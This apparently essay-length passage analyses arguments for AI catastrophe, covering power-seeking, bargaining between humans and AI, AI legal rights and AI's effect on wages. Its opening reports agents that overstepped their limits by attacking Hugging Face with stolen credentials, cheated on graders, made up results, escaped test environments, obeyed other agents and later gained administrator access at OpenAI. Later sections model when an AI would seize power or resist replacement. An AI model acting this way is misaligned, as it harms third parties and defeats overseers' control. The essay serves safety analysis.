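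A few agents did act on their objections. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third proposed to the group that it email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that actually told one.

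This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the optimistic view of language models. The agents understood their instructions and the moral objections, but in most cases this understanding did not change what they did. They also took the kind of wide view of their situation that worried Müller and Cannon, moving from a flaw in one program to how the test worked, and then to a company that might hold information about the test. Many of them then asked whether they ought to be doing this, and nearly all carried on. If we can take their written reasoning at face value, this looks much like moral insight with too little moral motivation.

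Ambiguous instructions cannot explain much of this behavior either. In Palisade's test, the models had two conflicting orders. ExploitGym's instructions clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw and said they would fail if they did anything else. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

The agents' training explains more of their behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the code that graded the model's work, had increased during the run. Training then reinforced this cheating. Reward misspecification, which had no alarming effects in a boat-racing game, therefore still affected a highly capable language model.

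Misgeneralisation probably contributed too. OpenAI trains some agents to work together, and believes this is how others learned to look for collaborators when they were meant to work alone. The agents could also be too quick to take orders from one another. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover harming a real company. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Developers usually want agents to follow instructions, but this one had learned to follow them from the wrong source.

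### Pursuit of a task or of power

The incident is strong evidence for Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents will in fact pursue things useful for their goals. Two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted infrastructure or credentials, and nobody had trained them to value Hugging Face's credentials in particular. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and other broadly useful capabilities for the group.

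The agents didn't treat their own survival as Bostrom's list might suggest. They repeatedly volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn something about the scorer. One had a large budget left and worried about wasting its chance. But it had already seen its flag by cheating, which it thought would disqualify it, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that values survival only as a means should reason this way, since staying alive is no use to it once it can't succeed. But this doesn't explain why the agent cared whether the others succeeded. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", even when this did nothing for their own scores.

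The goal of passing a test also differs from the open-ended goals in most arguments for catastrophe, but a limited goal can still lead to a good deal of power-seeking if the agent can't achieve it and hasn't learned to give up. If an agent's goal is to make 100 paperclips and it has almost certainly made them, a slight dislike of causing harm could restrain it. But if nothing an agent is allowed to do could achieve its goal, even a forbidden action with a small chance of success is worth trying, unless the agent cares enough about the harm.

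Import AI (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that the agents' motives and achievements were both far worse than she had expected. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and might have communicated, hidden information and influenced the evaluator because these were useful ways to do that. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, similarly told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

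The reader is probably right about how the attack began, but that offers little comfort, since the paperclip maximiser isn't malicious either. The simpler explanation matters more for how easily developers can prevent a repeat. If agents attack third parties mainly because they are stuck, training them to stop when a task is impossible should help. OpenAI found that running the agents with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, though ordinary instructions might have less effect on an agent under pressure from hundreds of others.

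Cotra's estimate goes beyond what the investigation established about motives. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people rather than from automatic checks, and the agents' stated aims concerned scores, solutions and helping one another. None of this amounts to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, in which agents seek enough power to disempower humanity. The agents' behaviour shows that they gave too little weight to harming a company, but we can't infer from this how much weight they would give to harming everyone.

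The incident was extreme, but The Decoder reports 44 such cases in METR's records. In some, the agents made up results or escaped from a test environment, and in others they did things their users didn't want. This is a count of known cases, with no figure for how many runs went well, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents behave like this.

The investigation's terms also excluded the question that matters most for the argument about catastrophe, which is whether the same agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. According to OpenAI, over the next six days agents turned back to the company's own networks and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine why the agents did this.

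## Whether an AI that wants power would take it from humans

An AI that seeks power could fight humans for it, but it could also bargain or trade with them, or get what it needs without affecting them at all. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Gaining power over people always makes them subject to it, but a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to without taking it from anyone, and the patients gain some too.

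Instrumental convergence is about power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals. To conclude that humans will lose power, we also need an argument that AI would gain its power at their expense.

### The case for seizure

Bostrom gave two reasons to expect an AI that wants power to take it from humans. Humans have resources that the AI could use, and they might threaten it, for example by switching it off or building a rival. An AI could also ruin people's lives without controlling anyone, by taking the resources they need to live.

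In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so would be useful for so many misaligned goals. Gallow rejects the inference from the fact that something would be useful to an AI to the conclusion that the AI will pursue it. The inference is much more plausible if the AI has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could defeat everyone else. An attempt would then carry little risk, and Tarsney's results suggest that most agents would find near-absolute power tempting.

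In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) sort AI systems by how a conflict with humanity would probably go. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system, with roughly human-level abilities, has some chance of winning but could also lose badly. They expect moderate-power systems to be the most common kind in the short and medium term.

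Even a moderately powerful system might gain from attacking first, while it still has the advantage of surprise. It would also have reason to make the attack as devastating as possible, because if it killed only the chief executive who tried to shut it down, a much larger group of people would retaliate. Humans have a similar reason to disable a dangerous AI permanently.

Bales adds that an AI has a reason to control people only if its abilities fall within a "Goldilocks zone". It must be strong enough to control them, but weak enough that it could still benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. AI might pass through this zone gradually or skip it. An AI beyond the zone could still endanger people because it might want their resources.

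### How large a lead AI could have

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that greater intelligence would give AI a decisive advantage. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) People often argue that a more intelligent machine would dominate humans just as humans, being more intelligent, dominate other animals. Grace replies that human power comes mostly from sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

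This is a good reason not to expect one slightly superhuman system to outdo a whole society. But AI systems can share discoveries too, and Grace guesses they would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near superintelligent, yet hundreds of them were pooling their findings within days.

Grace also argues that we should compare AI agents with humans who have the best available AI tools. An agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022. If people always have tools that match what agents can do, the agents' lead may stay small, giving people more time to respond. Grace accepts that agents would keep an advantage in fast-changing situations, where consulting a tool takes a person too long. She expects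 this to matter less for large one-off tasks, such as a piece of advanced science.

A struggle for control could well change quickly. People would need defensive tools they could trust, since using AI that sided with the attacker would be worse than using none.

The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that making slightly but consistently better decisions would be enough for an AI to beat humans. Its example is the video game Dota 2, where it estimates that every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player eight such steps above average would have odds of about 6,561 to 1. But eight steps is a large lead, and a single step gives odds of only 3 to 1. Both teams also start a match on equal terms, whereas an AI might start with no money, allies or legal standing. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500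 a year more than average, which suggests that intelligence doesn't easily overcome other disadvantages.

Nobody knows how large the lead would be, so it is worth asking what an AI would do with different chances of winning.

### A bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. If both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they should be able to agree on a division close to that outcome without fighting.

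Suppose humans and an AI are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability $p$, and each side loses $c$ in the process. On average, the AI gets $p-c$ from fighting and humans get $1-p-c$. If they instead agree to give the AI a share $x$, humans keep $1-x$. The AI prefers this deal to war if $x>p-c$. Humans prefer it if $1-x>1-p-c$, which means $x<p+c$. So if each side cares only about its average share, both prefer any deal in the range

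$$p-c<x<p+c$$

The table shows this range when fighting costs each side 0.1.

| AI's chance of winning | AI's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| 90% | 80–100% | 0–20% |

Peace can therefore be rational even for an AI that cares nothing about people and would probably beat them. If it had a 90% chance of winning but would get only 80% of the total on average by fighting, it would do better to accept 85% and leave humans the rest.

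But humans could lose most of their share even without a war. As the AI's chance of winning one rises from 30% to 90%, the largest share humans can hope for falls from 80% to 20%, and at 90% they would accept as little as 5% rather than fight. An AI could therefore end up with nearly everything without using force, because both sides would know that it would probably win a war.

Humans keep more if fighting would do the AI more harm. If its losses from war would be 0.4 instead of 0.1, the AI would accept any share above 50%, even with a 90% chance of winning. Bales gives the example of humans with very destructive weapons that they could still use after being attacked. Seizing Earth might then not be worth the risk. If only humans would suffer heavily in a war, they would have to accept worse deals. If an AI were certain to win without losses, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a superintelligence,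 it would have no selfish reason to leave humans anything.

### Why a bargain could fail

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, we need to explain why wars happen. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) lists four possible reasons: one side knows something the other doesn't, promises aren't credible, the sides can't divide what they are fighting over, or keeping the peace is expensive.

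An AI might well know more about its own abilities than humans do. Suppose humans think it has a 30% chance of winning a fight, but it knows the true figure is 60%. If fighting would leave each side worse off by 10% of what is at stake, humans will offer the AI at most 40% and it will demand at least 50%, so they can't agree. The AI could try to prove its strength, but that might show people how to defend themselves.

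Promises are a more serious problem if AI is getting stronger. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a war against humans is 30% this year but will be 90% in each of the following nine years. A war now would settle who controls the resources for all ten years, with each side losing the equivalent of a tenth of each year's resources. If humans fight now, they can expect 60% of the resources every year, or six years' worth in total. If they wait, they can count on at most 20% in each later year. Even if the AI let them keep everything this year, they would get only 2.8 years' worth, so they would do better to attack now.

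A deal that gave humans 65% every year would be better for both sides than a war now. The AI would get 35% instead of the 20% it could expect from war. But from next year it could get 80% by fighting, so humans have no reason to believe it would keep the deal. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would benefit from a promise that one of them will later want to break.

Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that the growth of Athens's power and the alarm it caused in Sparta "made war inevitable". In the model, war is avoidable, because humans would hold back if they could rely on the AI's promises.

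The trap can also work in reverse when developers are about to replace an AI with a newer system, because the AI's chance of winning will soon fall to zero. If its chance of winning is 30% today, it can expect 20% from fighting and nothing from waiting, so it has a reason to fight unless it trusts someone's promise to let it continue.

Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first. Suppose the AI would win 65% of the time if it attacked first, but only 35% of the time if humans did. If fighting loses each side the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake, each expects to get 55% by attacking first. No deal can give both sides that much. According to the course notes *Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, Fearon thought that first-strike advantages were more likely to narrow the range of acceptable deals than to eliminate it, and that wars to stop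 a rival from growing stronger were more common.

Powell also finds this mechanism in bargaining over anything that affects future power. This is especially difficult with AI, because much of what it might ask for, such as more computing power, would improve its chances in the next dispute.

### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein think the law makes conflict more likely by treating AI systems as property. A company owns all of its AI's time and everything the AI earns. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is less valuable to the company than one that shares 80%, so the company has a strong reason to retrain or replace the first. An AI with goals of its own can expect this, so it has a reason to resist.

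They describe the result with a simple game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores humans** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AI attacks humans** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking unless it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different game might fit better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest such problem to solve.

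In this situation, threatening to punish the AI achieves little, since it already expects humans to destroy it. Giving it a right not to be switched off may not help much either. This could work if the AI got 1,500 by obeying humans, more than the 1,000 it gets when both sides attack, and humans got 3,500, more than they get by leaving it alone. But the two sides need more than 4,000 to share, so this would fail if a successful attack on the AI were worth only 3,999 to humans. Humans also give something up by granting such a right, so the AI might reasonably expect them to repeal it.

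Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Contracts can benefit both parties. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. At a price of 3, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Without courts, the buyer may take the goods and refuse to pay, or the seller may take the money and deliver nothing, so they might never trade. Enforceable contracts solve this problem. An AI could then, for example, sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to spend on its own goals.

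A contract between humans and an AI not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because the victim of a breach wouldn't be left to sue. But many smaller contracts could give each side an income that it would lose by attacking. For example, if each side had 3,000 and trade added 500 a year, then after four years peace would be worth 5,000 to each side. If a successful surprise attack were also worth 5,000, peace would be worth more every year after that. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it.

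Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. An AI that expects humans to attack would still do better to attack them, so peace requires each side to believe that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law can help by giving both sides shared expectations.

Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have it even if AI surpassed them at every valuable task, because AI's time might be too valuable to spend on the less important ones. But an AI that could buy the same services from other AI systems would have less to lose by attacking humans. Bales cites Martin and colleagues (2008), who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many other countries can make it more likely.

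Another worry is that an AI would use its rights to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that wherever these rights make a difference, the expected effect is beneficial. This seems too optimistic about how much humans would keep. Suppose trade raises what the AI would lose by fighting from 10% to 20% of everything at stake, but the wealth it gains raises its chance of winning from 30% to 90%. The smallest share it would accept instead of fighting then rises from 20% to 70%. The two sides might remain at peace, but humans would keep at most 30%.

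### Pursuing strange goals lawfully

Some critics think that an AI with strange goals would usually have no need to fight, because it could get what it wanted by trading, compromising and using the courts. Just as people who want a bigger house generally earn the money for it, a paperclip maximiser could run a paperclip company. These critics deny that people obey the law because they share the same goals, since people who did would have little need for criminal law. They also expect legal institutions to adapt as AI improves, partly by using AI themselves. They compare this to genetically enhanced people gradually joining society, where some of them would become police officers and judges.

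The critics are right that having unusual goals doesn't make an agent a criminal. But an AI that is property can't own a paperclip company or keep its wages, so it lacks most lawful ways of pursuing its own goals. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to do these things. Grace, however, lists the lack of pay and legal rights among the obstacles to AI systems accumulating power. Both points seem correct, because these rights would give AI systems less reason to fight humans but more resources to fight with.

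The law restrains people partly because hardly anyone could defeat the police. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating everyone would have much less reason to obey. Property law might also not keep protecting humans once machines did most of the work. Even far weaker systems may break the rules when legitimate methods fail, as the agents in ExploitGym did.

In a related objection, Grace says the usual argument for catastrophe would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek resources and can do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but we don't generally expect them to wipe out humanity. Defenders of the argument could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be that dangerous. Grace says that if these differences matter, the argument has to include them.

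That seems fair, and the point about people is probably the most important. A company that set out to destroy humanity would need its employees to cooperate, and would be destroying its customers. The comparison with corporations is therefore reassuring only while AI depends on people. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

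### Which outcomes would be catastrophic

Humans could lose power in several ways, and some are much worse than others. Bales distinguishes three: domination, where AI has illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people can no longer build good lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, where humanity has little or no influence over how civilisation develops.

Large-scale incapacitation would be a catastrophe, since it includes people losing access to food and shelter. An AI with modest goals would have little reason to cause it. But an AI with open-ended goals might take everything people need, and many AIs with modest goals could have the same effect if each took a little.

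Domination is harder to judge. A good basketball coach has power over the players but uses it for their benefit and with their consent. An AI that employed people for its own purposes might pay them well enough to live comfortably, but on some accounts it would still dominate them simply because it wasn't using its power for their benefit.

Disenfranchisement could accompany either of these or occur without them. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People could still have good lives and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what happened. He leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment. Carlsmith's sixth premise, that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would be an existential catastrophe, is much less obvious here than if people were starving.

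The shares in the bargaining model can be misleading for the same reason. If AI had increased the total a hundredfold, even a five per cent share would be five times as much as humans have today.

Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we assume AI systems will be vastly more capable than humans and have open-ended goals. But he considers the arguments for these assumptions speculative and is sceptical that a takeover will happen.

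Even an agreement that let humans keep Earth might not last. AI systems that had spread across the galaxy would be far stronger than when they made the agreement, so humans would have to hope that the systems cared about them at least a little, or that taking Earth still wasn't worth the effort.

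## What happens to human wages when AI can do all the work

According to the economic argument, employers who find AI labour cheaper than people could drive what a person can earn below the subsistence wage, even if no AI seeks power or breaks a bargain. Economists often object that comparative advantage lets someone who is worse than a machine at everything still find paid work. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than someone else would.

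### Useful work at a starvation wage

Suppose an AI can write 100 units of code or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 unit or cook 2 meals. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up two units of code for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the person spends an hour cooking instead of coding, they produce two more meals and one less unit of code. The AI can then cook two fewer meals and use the 2.4 minutes saved to write four more units of code. The total number of meals stays the same, and there are three more units of code.

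So the person should cook, and someone should be willing to pay for it. But nobody will pay more for an hour of human cooking than for the 2.4 minutes of AI time that would produce the same two meals, so the person can earn at most 1/25 of the price of an AI hour. If people want so few meals that human cooks can supply them all, the pay could drop as low as 1/100 of the price of an AI hour, which is what the person could earn by coding.

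Whether anyone can live on this wage depends on the price of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs only 1 kWh of electricity, ten hours of cooking earn at most 0.4 kWh, while a day's food contains about 2.3 kWh. If computing hardware is so scarce that firms will pay the equivalent of 100 kWh for an AI hour, a single hour of cooking can earn 4 kWh. The cook's skill and comparative advantage are the same in both cases. A cook who works ten hours a day earns as much energy as a day's food contains when an AI hour costs about 5.8 kWh, not counting rent, clothes or the energy lost in growing food.

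Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same objection to comparative advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task.) The principle shows that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't show that humans would earn enough to eat. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in "a handful of residual tasks" while earning a fraction of their present wages.

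### Scarce compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

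Smith argues that AI is limited by compute, much as the investor is limited by time. Suppose a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value. It therefore makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

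This works as long as there is enough engineering worth more than $1,000 left to do. Once there isn't, some compute will go to medicine, and AI appointments will start to compete with human ones. The doctor can then charge a fifth of the price of an AI appointment. If AI appointments become so common that their price falls from $1,000 to $50, she can charge $10.

Smith anticipates the reply that compute will become very cheap. He says that a society with more AI will be richer and will want more of everything, which raises the value of AI's best uses. On this view, using AI for anything else means giving up more and more value, however much AI there is. He suggests that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people wouldn't hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

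In a repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2026) says he claimed only that good jobs for everyone were possible, although many readers thought he was promising them. He says such jobs depend on some limit that applies to AI and not to people. Compute could be such a limit because human brains don't use any, but energy isn't one because people need it too. He now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need to live. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his original essay, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions differ too much from those it was meant for.

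Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Running around the clock, 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 720 million people on a 40-hour week, and the world has more than three billion workers. Compute for the best models therefore looks scarce enough for Smith's limit to apply for the next year or two. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

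Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the price of an AI hour in the cooking example started at 100 kWh and fell at this rate, a human cook would earn 40 kWh for ten hours of work at first, about 3 kWh a year later and about 0.24 kWh the year after that. This could happen even while firms paid ever more for the best models, because a human cook competes with the cheapest model that can cook. Smith treats AI as a single scarce thing, which is probably the main weakness of the argument.

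### The horse comparison

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Smith considers this the most worrying limit to his argument. Horses were replaced because they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. They were no worse at pulling than before, and the calories to feed them were getting cheaper.

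Suppose a horse earns its owner $5 a day and costs $2 to feed and $2 to stable, so it's worth keeping. If a garage owner then offers $4 a day for the stable, keeping the horse loses a dollar a day, even though it works as well as before.

People could be in the same position if machines bid up the price of something both need. Smith thinks this would most likely be energy. AI's owners, he says, could bid its price so high that people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Moravec similarly predicted that robots would outbid people for the necessities of life. Something similar has already happened in markets on a smaller scale. Smith cites farm businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

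He gives two reasons to doubt that AI will do this to everyone. Governments would probably step in if people were starving, and energy may not be what limits the supply of AI. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have hardly changed, so the rising cost must come from something else. If the limit is a shortage of chip factories, starving people to save energy wouldn't produce much more AI.

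The second reason could stop being true if AI systems learned to build chip factories cheaply. The first is political, and it is the biggest difference between people and horses. Horses owned no land and could not vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. The comparison with horses is good evidence that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any minimum wage, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to people who could no longer earn one.

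### More workers on the same land

Barnett turns the horse problem into a growth model. He starts from a standard formula for total output $Y$, known as a Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$Y=AL^aK^b$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, and $K$ is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are positive and add up to at most 1. If AI can replace people in every task, its work counts as part of $L$. In a competitive market, the wage $w$ equals the output that one more unit of labour adds:

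$$w=\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L}=aAL^{a-1}K^b$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.6, and AI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold while nothing else changes. Wages would fall by a factor of $1{,}000^{0.4}$, or about sixteen, so someone who earned $50,000 a year would earn about $3,200.

Technology and capital would change too. Wages would hold steady if technology became sixteen times more productive, or, with $b$ at 0.4, if capital also grew a thousandfold. Barnett expects some kinds of capital to lag behind at first. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. But AI could also help build the railways and do the research that improves technology.

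A permanent problem arises only if production needs something that nobody can make more of. Barnett's example is land, $W$, which gives $Y=AL^aK^bW^c$. If the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by half when labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, and by three-quarters when both grow a millionfold. Technology would only have to double or quadruple, respectively, to make up for this. So a fixed resource won't lower wages by much unless it is very important to production or technology has almost stopped improving.

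Barnett thinks technology will eventually stop improving. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point there will be little left to discover, and each additional worker will have to share the same land and energy with all the others. This was normal before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than technology improved, which kept most people extremely poor.

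In those days starvation kept wages from staying below subsistence. When pay fell too low, people died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. AI labour would remove this floor, because machines could keep supplying labour at any wage that covered their energy. Barnett expects machines eventually to do more work than a person for the same energy or less, since they don't get tired and people didn't evolve to be productive in a modern economy.

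He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He would put the first figure higher if he weren't somewhat hopeful about technology, and he allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people. These probabilities are his personal judgements rather than results from the model. The limits of technology are a strong reason to think wages can't rise forever, but 1% growth could continue for a very long time before reaching those limits. His forecast for this century therefore depends on AI either making most of the possible discoveries quickly or growing faster than capital in the meantime.

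He also stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, public payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the automation of all human labour inevitable and expect it to make most people much better off even as their wages collapse.

### The last task

In Barnett's model, AI adds to the supply of labour from the start, but other economists have asked what happens when machines take over one task at a time. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson argued that wages would first rise and then fall. While computers do only the few jobs that suit them best, better computers make people in the other jobs more productive. Once computers can do most jobs, people increasingly compete with them, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

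A simple example shows how sharply wages could change direction. Suppose every product requires one hour of work on each of ten tasks, and people can work 100 hours in total. Machines work exactly as well as people at any task they can do.

| Machine hours | Tasks machines can do | Products made | Pay for an hour of human work | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 0.1 products | 100% |
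| 1,000 | Nine | 100 | 1 product | 100% |
| 1,000 | All ten | 110 | 0.1 products | 9% |
| 9,900 | All ten | 1,000 | 0.1 products | 1% |

When machines do nine of the ten tasks, people spend all their time on the tenth. There are more machine hours than anyone can use, so their price is zero, and each additional hour of human work allows one more product to be made. Once machines can also do the tenth task, an hour of human work is just one of the ten hours that a product needs, so wages fall by 90% even though output rises by 10%.

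In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this problem in much more detail. In Smith's summary, workers with scarce skills crowd into a shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do, and wages collapse suddenly when machines take over the last of them. Wages don't fall to zero, because labour then earns the same return as capital. If a few tasks remain that only people can do, wages can instead rise without limit. Korinek and Suh also find that fixed resources such as land would push wages down in the long run, while AI-driven innovation would push them up.

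Smith distrusts a model whose results depend so heavily on whether machines can do the last task. That seems reasonable, since real firms often find ways to do without a task that has become too expensive. But his own optimism depends on compute remaining scarce, which is an equally fragile condition.

The example also suggests that the cliff isn't inevitable, because wages collapse only if there are plenty of machines to take over the work. If there had been only 500 machine hours when machines became able to do the tenth task, wages would have been 0.1 products an hour both before and after. People would already have been doing some of the other nine tasks alongside the machines, so their work on the tenth would have earned nothing extra.

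### Wages as the price of saved compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes what happens once AI can do every task. Restrepo assumes that for every kind of work $\omega$, some finite amount of compute $\alpha(\omega)$ can do what a person does in an hour, and that the supply of compute grows without bound. He assumes only that automating everything is possible, not that it is worthwhile.

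He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, which might include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, must expand for the economy to keep growing, because its price would otherwise become exorbitant. The economy can keep growing without an increase in supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or, he suggests, academic economics.

Restrepo proves that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage suggests that people and machines should specialise. If people alone grew the food, its supply would remain the same while machines made more and more of everything else. Eventually it would be worth using some machines to grow food.

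From then on, a worker is worth whatever compute they save. If an extra unit of compute adds $A$ to the economy's output, and a worker's skill $s$ can at best save $\text{CEU}(s)$ units of compute an hour, their wage is

$$W(s)=A\times\text{CEU}(s)$$

(CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, and $A$ no longer means the level of technology, as it did in Barnett's formula.) The cook's wage of 1/25 of an AI hour is an example. People who do supplementary work that nobody has bothered to automate earn less than this, as a cook would if human cooks supplied all the meals. If they earned more, automating their jobs would be worthwhile.

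As compute grows, output grows but wages don't, so the share of income that goes to workers (the labour share) tends to zero. The last two rows of the table above show the same pattern. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs up to $10^{18}$ operations a second, or about $10^{28}$ for ten billion people, while all the world's computers could one day perform $10^{54}$. People would then contribute about one part in $10^{26}$ of the total computation.

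These figures may exaggerate how much compute it takes to replace a person. By Restrepo's own estimates, the world's computers together perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Yet Epoch AI expects far more agents than that to be running soon. The compute needed to do a job caps its wage, and the job could need much less compute than a brain uses.

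Restrepo's model conflicts with Smith's claim that the value of AI's time rises without limit. If technology is fixed, adding compute never makes an extra unit more valuable, and $A$ settles at a constant. But Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Technology then multiplies the contribution of both compute and labour, so his equations imply that wages keep rising as long as technology improves. In one version, doubling compute eventually doubles the level of technology. Output then quadruples while wages only double, so labour's share of output halves. Smith would then be right about pay, even though workers' share of output would shrink towards zero.

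### A place without AI

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level in an economy without AI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone where nobody used AI and produce what they would have produced before it existed. Since this would be more than they were adding to the AI economy, total output would rise. But a competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so total wages can't fall that far.

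The comparison is with a world that has no compute, which is a low standard. In the table, workers earn 0.1 products an hour both before there are any machines and after machines can do everything. This satisfies the theorem, but people who had become used to earning a whole product an hour would be much worse off. The theorem also covers only the total, so some people could lose a great deal while others gained.

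More importantly, the proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails in that case. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of both. He also shows that the total of wages and land income would still rise, though this would help landowners more than workers who rent.

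Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If nothing essential is in fixed supply, wages can't fall below what people could earn without AI. If something essential is in fixed supply and machines can use it too, wages can fall below that level, and people may lose the resource to machines, as horses lost their stables to cars. Wages then depend on how much land and energy a person needs, and on how quickly AI can get more out of both.

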